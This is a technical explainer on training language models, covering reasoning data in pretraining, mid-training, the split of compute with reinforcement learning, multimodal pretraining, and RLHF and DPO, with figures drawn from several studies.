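Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus combines filtering with rewriting. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's own comparison, in which 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens scored 3 and 7 points higher with Nemotron-CC than with two corpora that were only filtered. The filters also differed, so rewriting may not explain the whole gain. Allen-Zhu's models also trained on Nemotron-CC and still mostly failed the birth-year test, so rewording facts evidently doesn't teach a model to combine them.

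Text with worked reasoning can teach a model to reason, but it leaves less room for plain facts in the training data. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, mixing general mathematical web text with worked solutions. The loss on solutions to school-level word problems was 1.785 with no worked solutions in the mixture, 1.608 with 20%, and 1.768 with 50%.

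They also analysed a simplified one-layer model that learns single facts and chains of facts. The best weight on single facts in training rises from about a third towards two thirds as the chains get longer and cover more of the facts. So training on longer reasoning examples can require more plain facts alongside them.

### Can fine-tuning replace early reasoning data?

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this question described here. They pretrained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each. One version was trained only on a general corpus. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens and came from 1.2 million carefully selected examples, a much larger and more varied set of 336 billion tokens, or both. They then fine-tuned all four on the selected examples and applied reinforcement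 learning to the two extremes.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Selected examples | 55.0 | 37.3 | not run |
| Large varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | not run |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Each column averages a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. The gap between training with no reasoning data and training with both kinds was 11 points before fine-tuning, 21 after it, and 19 after reinforcement learning. Adding the selected examples to the large set made no difference before fine-tuning but raised the score by 4 points afterward.

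Akter and colleagues doubled the first model's fine-tuning data to see whether the model could catch up. It reached 34.0, still below the weakest of the other three. (They report a rise from 26.6, but that figure appears to average several fine-tuning sets. On the same set, the model started from 29.9.) Doubling the large, varied fine-tuning set, whose quality was mixed, left the average almost unchanged and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points.

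Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for missing reasoning data, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They only tried doubling the fine-tuning data, and they had no mid-training stage. Their post-training also seems to have suited the baseline poorly. Its average on two exam-style tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, fell from 47.1 after pretraining to 38.9 at the end, while the average for the model with both kinds of data rose from 54.5 to 64.9. The testing set-ups differ, but a post-training recipe better suited to the baseline might have closed part of the gap.

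The advantage of the varied set is also hard to interpret. Training on 200 billion tokens drawn from 1.2 million examples means about 167,000 tokens per example, so that model must have been trained on each one several times. This repetition may explain some of its poor results.

Later work mostly supports an early start. Huang and colleagues kept worked solutions at 20% of all tokens in a 10,000-step run and varied when they were introduced. The final loss was 1.744 when the solutions were included from the start, 1.754 after a delay of 2,000 steps, and 1.853 after a delay of 6,000. The short delay raised the loss only slightly, and the long one also meant that the solutions made up a much larger share of the mixture once they were added. The experiment included no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it supports the claim about timing but does not test the claim about catching up.

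*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* found that, in models with 70 and 160 million parameters, a larger share of code in the training data did not compensate for adding it late. When code was added after 105 billion tokens, a mixture with 80% code did substantially worse than one with 10%.

Making up for data missing from pretraining may take a larger model or much longer fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that developers who rely on fine-tuning alone need a larger model to match one that saw the specialised data in pretraining. Allen-Zhu describes earlier experiments in which a model pretrained on error-free mathematics had not learned to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning the whole model taught it to do so only when the fine-tuning ran for about as long as pretraining. If that holds generally, developers can add a missing skill late, but only through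 something close to a second pretraining.

### What mid-training is for

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, stays fairly high for most of pretraining. Towards the end, developers lower it almost to zero so that the parameters settle, and many switch to their best data at the same time. *ReMiT* (2026) defines mid-training by these two changes. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues, adds a third, training on longer texts.

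Mid-training for the open model *ZGCM-1* (2026) used texts of up to 16,000 tokens, then 64,000, then 256,000. Ordinary pretraining data made up 13% of the first mixture and 9% of the last, to keep the model's coverage broad.

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what each training stage added to their own 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. Because a base model only continues text, they gave it the first few steps of another model's attempt and let it carry on.

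A training stage with better data, some instructions and a falling learning rate raised the rate of valid tool calls from 80% to 97%, but the model still fixed only 10.2% of the bugs. The next stage added transcripts of agents at work and texts of 32,000 tokens, and the share of bugs fixed rose to 27.3%. Training on longer texts, up to 256,000 tokens, raised it to 30.7%. Because the transcripts and the 32,000-token texts were added in the same stage, it's unclear how much each contributed.

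Mid-training can teach a model skills that post-training will need, and developers may do better to choose mid-training data for that purpose than for the highest score right after mid-training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes this argument for reinforcement learning, which can combine and strengthen skills the model learned in mid-training.

### How the split of compute moved

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to get useful gains from much more post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining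 and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model, because doing so on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too much time and too many experiments. (Total spending on development, experiments included, probably still rose.)

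That shift could not continue for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would equal that budget after eight months, and further growth would then require more total training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

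Shen and colleagues used their chess models to work out what the split should be. They predict the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, R, as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning, and C_ref a fixed reference amount. Pretraining helps both by lowering the loss, which raises the first term, and by adding tokens, which raises g, the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL. Under this law, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, from about 20% when the best model has 50 million parameters to 28% when it has 680 million.

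Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for large language models, since the law comes from chess experiments with compute budgets of at most 10^21 operations. The best split also depends on the aim. For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, and using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it further.

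### Failures and their signs

Web text can include questions and answers from tests that developers later use to evaluate the model. Scores on a contaminated benchmark partly measure memory. Developers search the corpus for long word sequences that also occur in the test, but this misses reworded and translated copies, which synthetic data can introduce. A model may have seen the test in training if it scores clearly lower on newly written questions of the same difficulty, or if it can complete a test question word for word from its first half.

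Moderate repetition of training data seems fairly harmless. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* found no overfitting after four passes, even with only 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues repeated data far more in one run, training on 277 million tokens of worked solutions alone about 36 times. The training loss fell to 0.2, while the loss on test solutions climbed to 7.5. This divergence is a sign of overfitting, and developers need text they have kept out of training to detect it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* models test loss as the training loss, which falls with more training, plus a gap that grows, so a few small runs can indicate when repetition will start to hurt.

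A domain can also be so rare in the corpus that later training stages have nothing to build on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning needed at least a little pretraining exposure to extend a skill to unfamiliar contexts. Average loss won't reveal the problem, because rare text hardly affects the average.

A better check is to give the base model problems from the domain, with a few worked steps to continue from, and sample many answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the base models Qin and colleagues tested, fixed 7.4% of the software bugs on the first attempt and 24.2% within eight attempts, but it fixed none of them every time. Post-training can build on these occasional successes. If the model solves almost none of the problems in any sample, the domain probably needs more text in pretraining or mid-training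 first.

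## Adding images, audio and video

Attention isn't limited to text, so developers can build models that also process images and sound. One way is to attach a trained image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, to a finished language model. The other is to train one network from the start on sequences that mix text with images and sound, which produces a native multimodal model.

### How an image becomes tokens

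In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut each image into squares of 32 × 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each square contains 3,072 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of the same length as a text token's. An image of 1,024 × 768 pixels becomes 32 × 24 = 768 tokens, which pass through the same layers as the surrounding text. Only text tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to use images but not to produce them.

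A model that also generates images needs a training target for them. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a tokenizer that replaces each small region of an image with one of about 131,000 codes. The model predicts the next code as it predicts the next word. An audio tokenizer similarly turns each second of sound into 40 tokens, using about 4,000 codes.

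Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, used diffusion instead. During training, a program mixes the vectors z₀ of an image with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) ε + t z₀

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and takes 25 steps, each in the direction it predicts.

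Sound and video fill a context quickly. At 40 tokens per second, an hour of speech takes 144,000 tokens. Tong and colleagues sampled video at one frame per second and shrank each frame to 224 × 224 pixels. In the variant that cuts frames into 14 × 14-pixel patches, each frame takes 256 tokens, so an hour of video takes about 920,000. Even then, the model misses whatever happens between frames.

### Attaching an encoder or training one network

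To attach an encoder, developers add a small layer that converts its vectors into a form the language model can process, then train the combined model further on images with text. This reuses two expensive networks, and Wu and colleagues describe it as the dominant method. One of their examples is Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI later trained with joint reinforcement learning on text and images.

The drawback is that the language model receives only what the encoder passes on. Many encoders are trained to match pictures with captions, so they can lose details that captions rarely include. Tong and colleagues note that such encoders can still be worse than image-compression networks at reconstructing fine detail.

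Native training requires a new pretraining run, with the mixture of text, images and sound chosen beforehand, but images can then influence the parameters that the model uses for text.

Some designs combine the two. Tong and colleagues trained their main network from scratch on mixed data, but fed it images through a frozen encoder, SigLIP 2. When they used raw pixels instead, the images it generated got worse, as did its answers to questions about images, though to a lesser degree. Its text prediction was marginally better than with any encoder. They think raw pixels could become competitive with more compute, which would mean that the encoder mostly reduces the compute needed.

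They also compared the two methods by taking one model pretrained on text alone and another pretrained on text, images and video, and fine-tuning both to answer questions about images. The model pretrained on all three did better with every encoder they tested. However, it had trained on 520 billion more tokens, so the result doesn't settle which method is better for the same compute.

Developers can also continue pretraining a finished text model on mixed data, but the mix evidently needs to include plenty of text. Khandelwal and colleagues tested two mixes on an 8.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 100 billion text tokens. With 10 billion tokens of text, 20 billion of images and 20 billion of audio, the loss on text jumped and did not settle. With 40 billion of text and 5 billion each of images and audio, the loss stayed close to their prediction.

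### Does seeing help with anything else?

Training on other kinds of data clearly helps models with visual tasks. Tong and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All of these models answered questions about images better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions alone. Other data also helped models predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. In runs of 200 billion tokens, a mixture with 1% navigation data worked nearly as well as mixtures with much more.

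Whether images help with text is harder to establish. In their largest data comparison, Tong and colleagues trained a model on 520 billion text tokens and 520 billion tokens of other material. The model has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them for each token. They compared its text prediction with that of a model trained on the text alone. Adding video without captions did no harm on web text and perhaps helped slightly. Adding captioned images gave the worst result. Tong and colleagues suspect the captions were the cause, because text prediction was worse when the captions' wording differed more from ordinary web text. On a collection of notes that differed more from the training text, every mixture did worse than text alone.

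Wu and colleagues measured models' performance on text tasks as well as their loss. They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. At the largest size, the average score on 16 text benchmarks rose from 44.8% without multimodal data to 46.0% with the most. On questions about mazes and maps described only in words, the score rose from 36.0% to 41.4%.

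They report that this spatial advantage grows with model size, but their detailed results don't show a steady rise. From the smallest size to the largest, the gaps are −0.3, 2.3, 6.0, 9.1, 0.4 and 5.5 points. The largest text-only model had scored 40.3% with only 25 billion tokens of training left, so much of the final gap could be noise. The multimodal models also had 30% more training tokens, including extra text from captions and illustrated documents, and that text alone might have helped.

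In a later experiment, *More Than Seeing*, the same group (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed that last problem by training pairs of models on identical sequences of 325 billion tokens. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received the same blank vector in place of every image token. The text, its order, the sequence lengths and the compute were the same for both.

Loss on pure text differed by at most 0.13% within a pair. Yet on 15 spatial reasoning tests given entirely in words, the largest model trained with images averaged 44.3%, compared with 39.9% for its blank-image partner. Over the course of training, the gains averaged 2.9 points for locating objects, 3.0 for navigation, 5.2 for planning how to stack blocks, and close to zero for relations between objects, geometry and everyday physics.

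This is the best evidence in the four studies that training on images improves abilities other than vision, because the paired models differ only in the content of their images. However, each model was trained only once. The models trained on real images scored higher at five of the six sizes, but by only about 1.2 points at the two sizes just below the largest. More training helped far more than images did. The largest blank-image model improved from 20.8% to 39.9% between 25 billion and 325 billion tokens.

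### Why one study finds interference

Khandelwal and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about text and images. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, on up to 150 billion tokens of text, images and audio, and measured only loss. They then fitted a scaling law in which the other modalities change how much data and how many parameters effectively serve the target modality. Leaving out repeated data, the two adjustments are

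D_eff = D × exp(Σ v_k h_k)

N_eff = N × exp(c (1 − h))

where D is the target's own number of tokens, h its share of the mixture, h_k the share of another modality k, and v_k the effect of that modality on the target. The number c describes how badly the target suffers from sharing the network.

For the effect of images on text, v is −0.558, and for text c is −0.46. Suppose a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens. Images then make up 1/11 of the mixture, and the formulas put the effective text data at 95% of its real amount and the effective parameters at 96%. With the exponent of 0.34 that Khandelwal and colleagues found for both, the parts of the text loss that depend on data and model size each rise by less than 2%, which would hardly change an average over text benchmarks.

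Audio had no clear effect on text or images. The fitted value for its effect on text was slightly positive, but refitting the law with one model size left out at a time produced variation larger than the effect. Audio loses the most from sharing the network. At 10% of the mixture, it effectively has 19% of the network's parameters, compared with 47% for images and 66% for text at the same share.

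The studies compare different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What changes | What stays fixed | Does the model learn to draw? | Effect on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Images and video added | Text tokens | Yes, by diffusion | About none from video, slight harm with captions |
| Wu and colleagues, images added | Image-text data added | Text tokens | No | Benchmark average about the same |
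| Wu and colleagues, images blanked | Content of the images | Everything else | No | Same loss, better spatial reasoning |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Shares of text, images and audio | Total tokens in some runs, text tokens in others | Yes, by predicting codes | Slightly higher loss |

Adding images to a model's training data while keeping all the text increases training compute. With a fixed compute budget, images displace text. Wu and colleagues calculated from their loss curves that a model trained with 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token needs about 17% more total compute to match the text loss of a text-only model. Adding those tokens while keeping the model size and all the text raises compute by 30%, which is more than enough. So adding images can reduce text performance when the compute budget is fixed, but not when it grows with the data. The blank-image experiment cannot detect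 this reduction because both models in a pair use the same compute on the image positions.

Spare capacity probably matters as well. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward networks, which improved text perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) from 15.9 to 15.1. Their later design replaced those networks with a mixture of experts, which lowered perplexity to 12.5 for the same compute, though with many more parameters in total. Many of the 256 experts came to specialise in text or in images. Khandelwal and colleagues, whose models had 16 experts, found no such separation and think that sharing experts explains the loss of capacity.

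Capacity doesn't fully explain how multimodal training affects text performance, though. At a budget of 10^21 operations, Tong and colleagues' dense multimodal model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model (lower is better). With a mixture of experts, which has more capacity, the multimodal model did slightly worse than the text-only one, at 12.3 against 12.0.

Learning to generate images may also cause interference. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted their law separately for understanding and generating images, text helped understanding (v = +0.400) and hurt generation (v = −0.716). Wu and colleagues' models don't generate images, so they avoid this competition. Tong and colleagues' models do, yet text improved the images they generated. Those models used diffusion and separate networks, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues used codes and shared experts.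 None of the four studies tests which of these differences explains the opposite results.

In *More Than Seeing*, images improved spatial reasoning but left text loss unchanged. This can happen because few tokens in ordinary text depend on keeping track of where things are.

### How much visual data a model needs

In Tong and colleagues' dense models, the best number of training tokens grew with compute (C) as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for images. These exponents imply that as a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the amount of image data it needs relative to text grows about 14-fold. A developer training one model on both must therefore use either more text than is efficient or too few images. With a mixture of experts, the exponents were 0.59 and 0.64, and by the same calculation the ratio grows only about 5-fold.

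Khandelwal and colleagues instead found the same exponent, 0.50, for text and images. Tong and colleagues measured how well the model removes noise from images, while Khandelwal and colleagues measured how well it predicts image codes and the accompanying text. The claim that vision needs more data than language may therefore hold only for some ways of learning images. For audio, the exponent was 0.38, so extra compute is better used for a larger model than for more recordings.

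Repeating images or audio also helps less than adding new data. In Khandelwal and colleagues' fit, a second pass over the same images is worth 63% as much as new images, a third pass 23% and a fifth 3%. For audio, a third pass is worth 43%. They advise against going much beyond two passes. However, their worked example for a far larger model repeats scarce audio 5.3 times, because the example gives all three modalities equal importance.

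### How failures show

Developers can easily miss weaker text scores unless they compare the model with a text-only one that has the same architecture and was trained on the same text tokens. The test should include writing unlike the training data, because Tong and colleagues found declines there that did not appear on web text.

A model may also answer questions about a picture from language alone. It can often give the colour of a banana without looking, because most bananas are yellow. In *More Than Seeing*, replacing images with blanks raised the loss on the accompanying text by only about 3% at small training budgets and 8% at the largest. Most of that text was predictable without the pictures, so training on it does little to teach a model to use them. The simplest check is to replace the test images with blank or unrelated ones and measure how much accuracy remains, since that accuracy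 does not depend on seeing the original images.

Benchmark scores suggest that Wu and colleagues' largest model was partly guessing. Without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 54.1% on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. On MMStar, which is meant to exclude questions that a model can answer without the image, it scored 30.2%, compared with 25% for picking at random among four options. On HallusionBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about images, the smallest model scored 52.3% and the largest 47.8%, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

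The models were even weaker at perceiving fine detail. The largest scored 8.9% on questions about charts and 5.4% on CountQA, a test of counting objects. These are small base models, and much larger systems do better, but this kind of weakness is worth checking for. Adding three worked examples to the prompt improved most of the spatial scores but lowered the score on another counting test, CountBench, from 34.1% to 23.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that examples help a model with the layout of a scene more than with recognising details.

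Lower image resolution is a simpler possible explanation for part of that drop. The limit for each image was cut from 1,536 tokens to 512 to fit the examples into the context. Under the lower limit, a screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels shrinks to roughly 960 × 544, and a letter 12 pixels high becomes 6 pixels high. Running the same questions at several resolutions would show whether the model failed to read the image or failed to reason about it.

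Tasks with many steps need separate scores for full completion and partial progress. In *More Than Seeing*, one problem was to build a tower of ten blocks. The largest blank-image model made six legal moves and stopped with one of the nine required connections in place, scoring 11% for partial progress and zero for completion. The matching model trained with images built the whole tower. Across all towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the blank-image model completed 13.0% of attempts and the image-trained model completed 16.6%.

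The distinction matters even more when a model operates a computer from screenshots, as in the benchmark OSWorld, because one misread button can ruin a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 36% of 20-step tasks, although on average it completes 61% of the steps before its first error.

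## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Supervised fine-tuning requires people to write example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mostly requires them to recognise good answers, which is often easier than writing them. RLHF also works for requests with no single correct answer, such as drafting an apology, where a program cannot check whether the response is correct.

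### From choices to a reward

The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, which usually come from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual reward model as a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the rewards of two answers, A and B, into a predicted preference:

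P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A difference of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. The loss is 0.29 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.1 higher than the other, and 1.39 if it scores it 1.1 lower.

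The predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. This also means that a reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. If half the raters want short answers and half want detailed ones, the reward model learns a reward difference near zero between the two kinds, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

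### Optimising against the reward

The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, then trains to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's answer, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy drifts towards answers that the starting model rarely produced. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift. An answer that has become ten times as likely adds 2.3β to the penalty.

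In each round the policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and a program subtracts the penalty. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected. PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction (often 20%) in one round.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers and may be badly wrong about very different ones. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Its effect is easy to calculate, since the policy that maximises the objective is

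π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If two answers were equally likely at the start and differ in reward by 1.1, training with β = 1 makes the better one 3 times as likely as the other, which matches the raters' 75%. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so the ratio rises to 9 at β = 0.5 and to about 60,000 at β = 0.1, where the model is nearly certain to choose the better answer over the other.

### Direct preference optimisation and AI judges

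Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this last formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can train the policy on the choices directly, with the loss

−log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind Olmo 3. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model, and adjusts most for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. With β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 75% requires the probability ratio of the two answers to shift by a factor of 60,000. If each answer has 200 tokens, however, that takes a change of less than 3% in each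 token's probability.

DPO also needs no sampling during training. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO. But the pairs are usually fixed in advance, so they include no comparisons of the new kinds of answer the model would write as it changes. PPO samples those answers but relies on the reward model to judge them.

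AI feedback replaces human raters with a model but keeps the same training algorithm. A model that already follows instructions compares answers using a written rubric, and developers use its choices as training data. This greatly reduces human work. But a single judge's systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, affects every label, whereas the individual biases of many human raters partly cancel out.

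### InstructGPT

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3 for a much wider range of requests, mostly from OpenAI's customers. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. The data sets were small compared with those used for pretraining, with about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

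The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so better prompting recovered part of the gain. InstructGPT also followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these tasks too but needed more careful prompting, which suggests that fine-tuning made existing abilities easier to use more than it added new ones.

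Reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the decline by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning.

### Does training on chat help with mathematics?

Comparisons of RLHF with RLVR, where a program checks the answers, normally vary both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. Every main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, and used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings.

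The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a checker, which compares the final answer with a known one, or an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the whole answer without access to the correct one. MATH500 and AIME test competition mathematics, and HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems first used to test Codex. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

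| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
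| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half web, half chat | Checker for web, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

On MATH500, the chat run, trained with the reward model, scored within three problems of the mathematics run, trained with the checker, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The mathematics run did slightly better on the harder AIME problems. On AlpacaEval, the chat run scored about twice as high as the mathematics run.

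Both the reward model and the more open-ended prompts contributed to that difference. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval when training used web prompts, but only 4.4 when it used mathematics prompts, presumably because solutions to mathematics problems leave little room for qualities other than correctness. With the reward model held fixed, the score rose steadily as the prompts became more open-ended. Training on more checked questions didn't substitute for these changes. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base with a checker and 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3.

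The chat gain also needed far more data than the mathematics gain. With 1,000 chat prompts, the model scored 76.4 on MATH500 and 34.8 on AlpacaEval. With 5,000, it scored 79.2 and 61.2. The runs with more prompts also trained for more steps, so either the extra prompts or the extra steps could be the cause. Imitating 5,000 chat examples through supervised fine-tuning did much worse, lowering MATH500 to 46.2 and AlpacaEval to 2.6.

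### Training on both

Of the joint runs in the table, the one that used the reward model for everything kept the mathematics gain and most of the chat gain. Using the checker on the mathematics half raised MATH500 by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5. In the runs with mixed rewards, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's 0 or 1, so the trade-off between mathematics and chat may partly reflect that scaling.

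They also trained in two stages, each with its own 5,000 prompts.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checker | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web, checker | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, reward model | Web, checker | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

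Training on mathematics and then on chat gave the best MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run. It improved on the base model by 11.6 points, compared with 8.2 and 7.6 for the two kinds of training separately, so the gains partly overlap. However, the two-stage runs had twice as much training, and no run had two stages of the same kind for comparison.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the order of training determines which gain lasts. The evidence is mixed, because the two open-ended tests gave different results. Ending with mathematics lowered the chat model's AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 but left its Arena-Hard score about the same. AlpacaEval also seems volatile. Its score rose only 2.7 points in the middle third of the chat run, then jumped from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last third. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of the joint runs with a different random seed, most scores moved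 by up to about 2 points, so small differences between orders mean little.

### How far the result carries

The pattern was similar for Qwen3-8B-Base. The chat run scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 63.6 on AlpacaEval, while the run trained on mathematics with the checker scored 82.4 and 35.6. The 4-billion-parameter chat model also kept its lead on AlpacaEval when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, scoring 21.9 to the mathematics model's 8.9. That gap was 13 points, compared with 31 under the first judge. No people rated the answers, so the reward model and both judges may share preferences that users don't have.

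All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and answered in a single turn of limited length without an extended chain of thought. The experiment did not test long conversations or agents that use tools. The runs also had no drift penalty (β = 0), so they tested a reward model without one of RLHF's usual safeguards.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, is the most informative comparison because it had already been post-trained. Chat training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 35.1, but its MATH500 score rose only from 43.6 to 47.2 and its HumanEval score from 54.9 to 56.7. The Qwen base model had gained almost 24 points on HumanEval, probably in large part because it learned to present code properly. One Qwen run scored 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through its prompts and 81.1% after five, and Yin and colleagues attribute such early swings to the response format.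 On another programming test, the 8-billion-parameter base model's score rose from 9.8% to 43.1% when the scoring program converted written-out line-break codes into actual line breaks.

Answer format can also distort multiple-choice scores. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) re-scored stored outputs from four 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLVR. Common scoring programs look for the answer in a typeset box, and the models had learned to put it there during training. On one science test, these programs showed a gain of 30.6 points, but the gain was only 9.8 points when answers stated in plain text were also counted. Across three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82% of the reported gain came from the change in format. Lyu found almost no effect on MATH500, because the base models already boxed their answers.

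Yin and colleagues' error count also supports the view that boxes are not the explanation there. Chat training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0% of problems, while format errors were only 1.8% to begin with. But Yin and colleagues counted endless repetition and restated problems as reasoning errors, so a model that learned to finish its answers would also appear to reason better.

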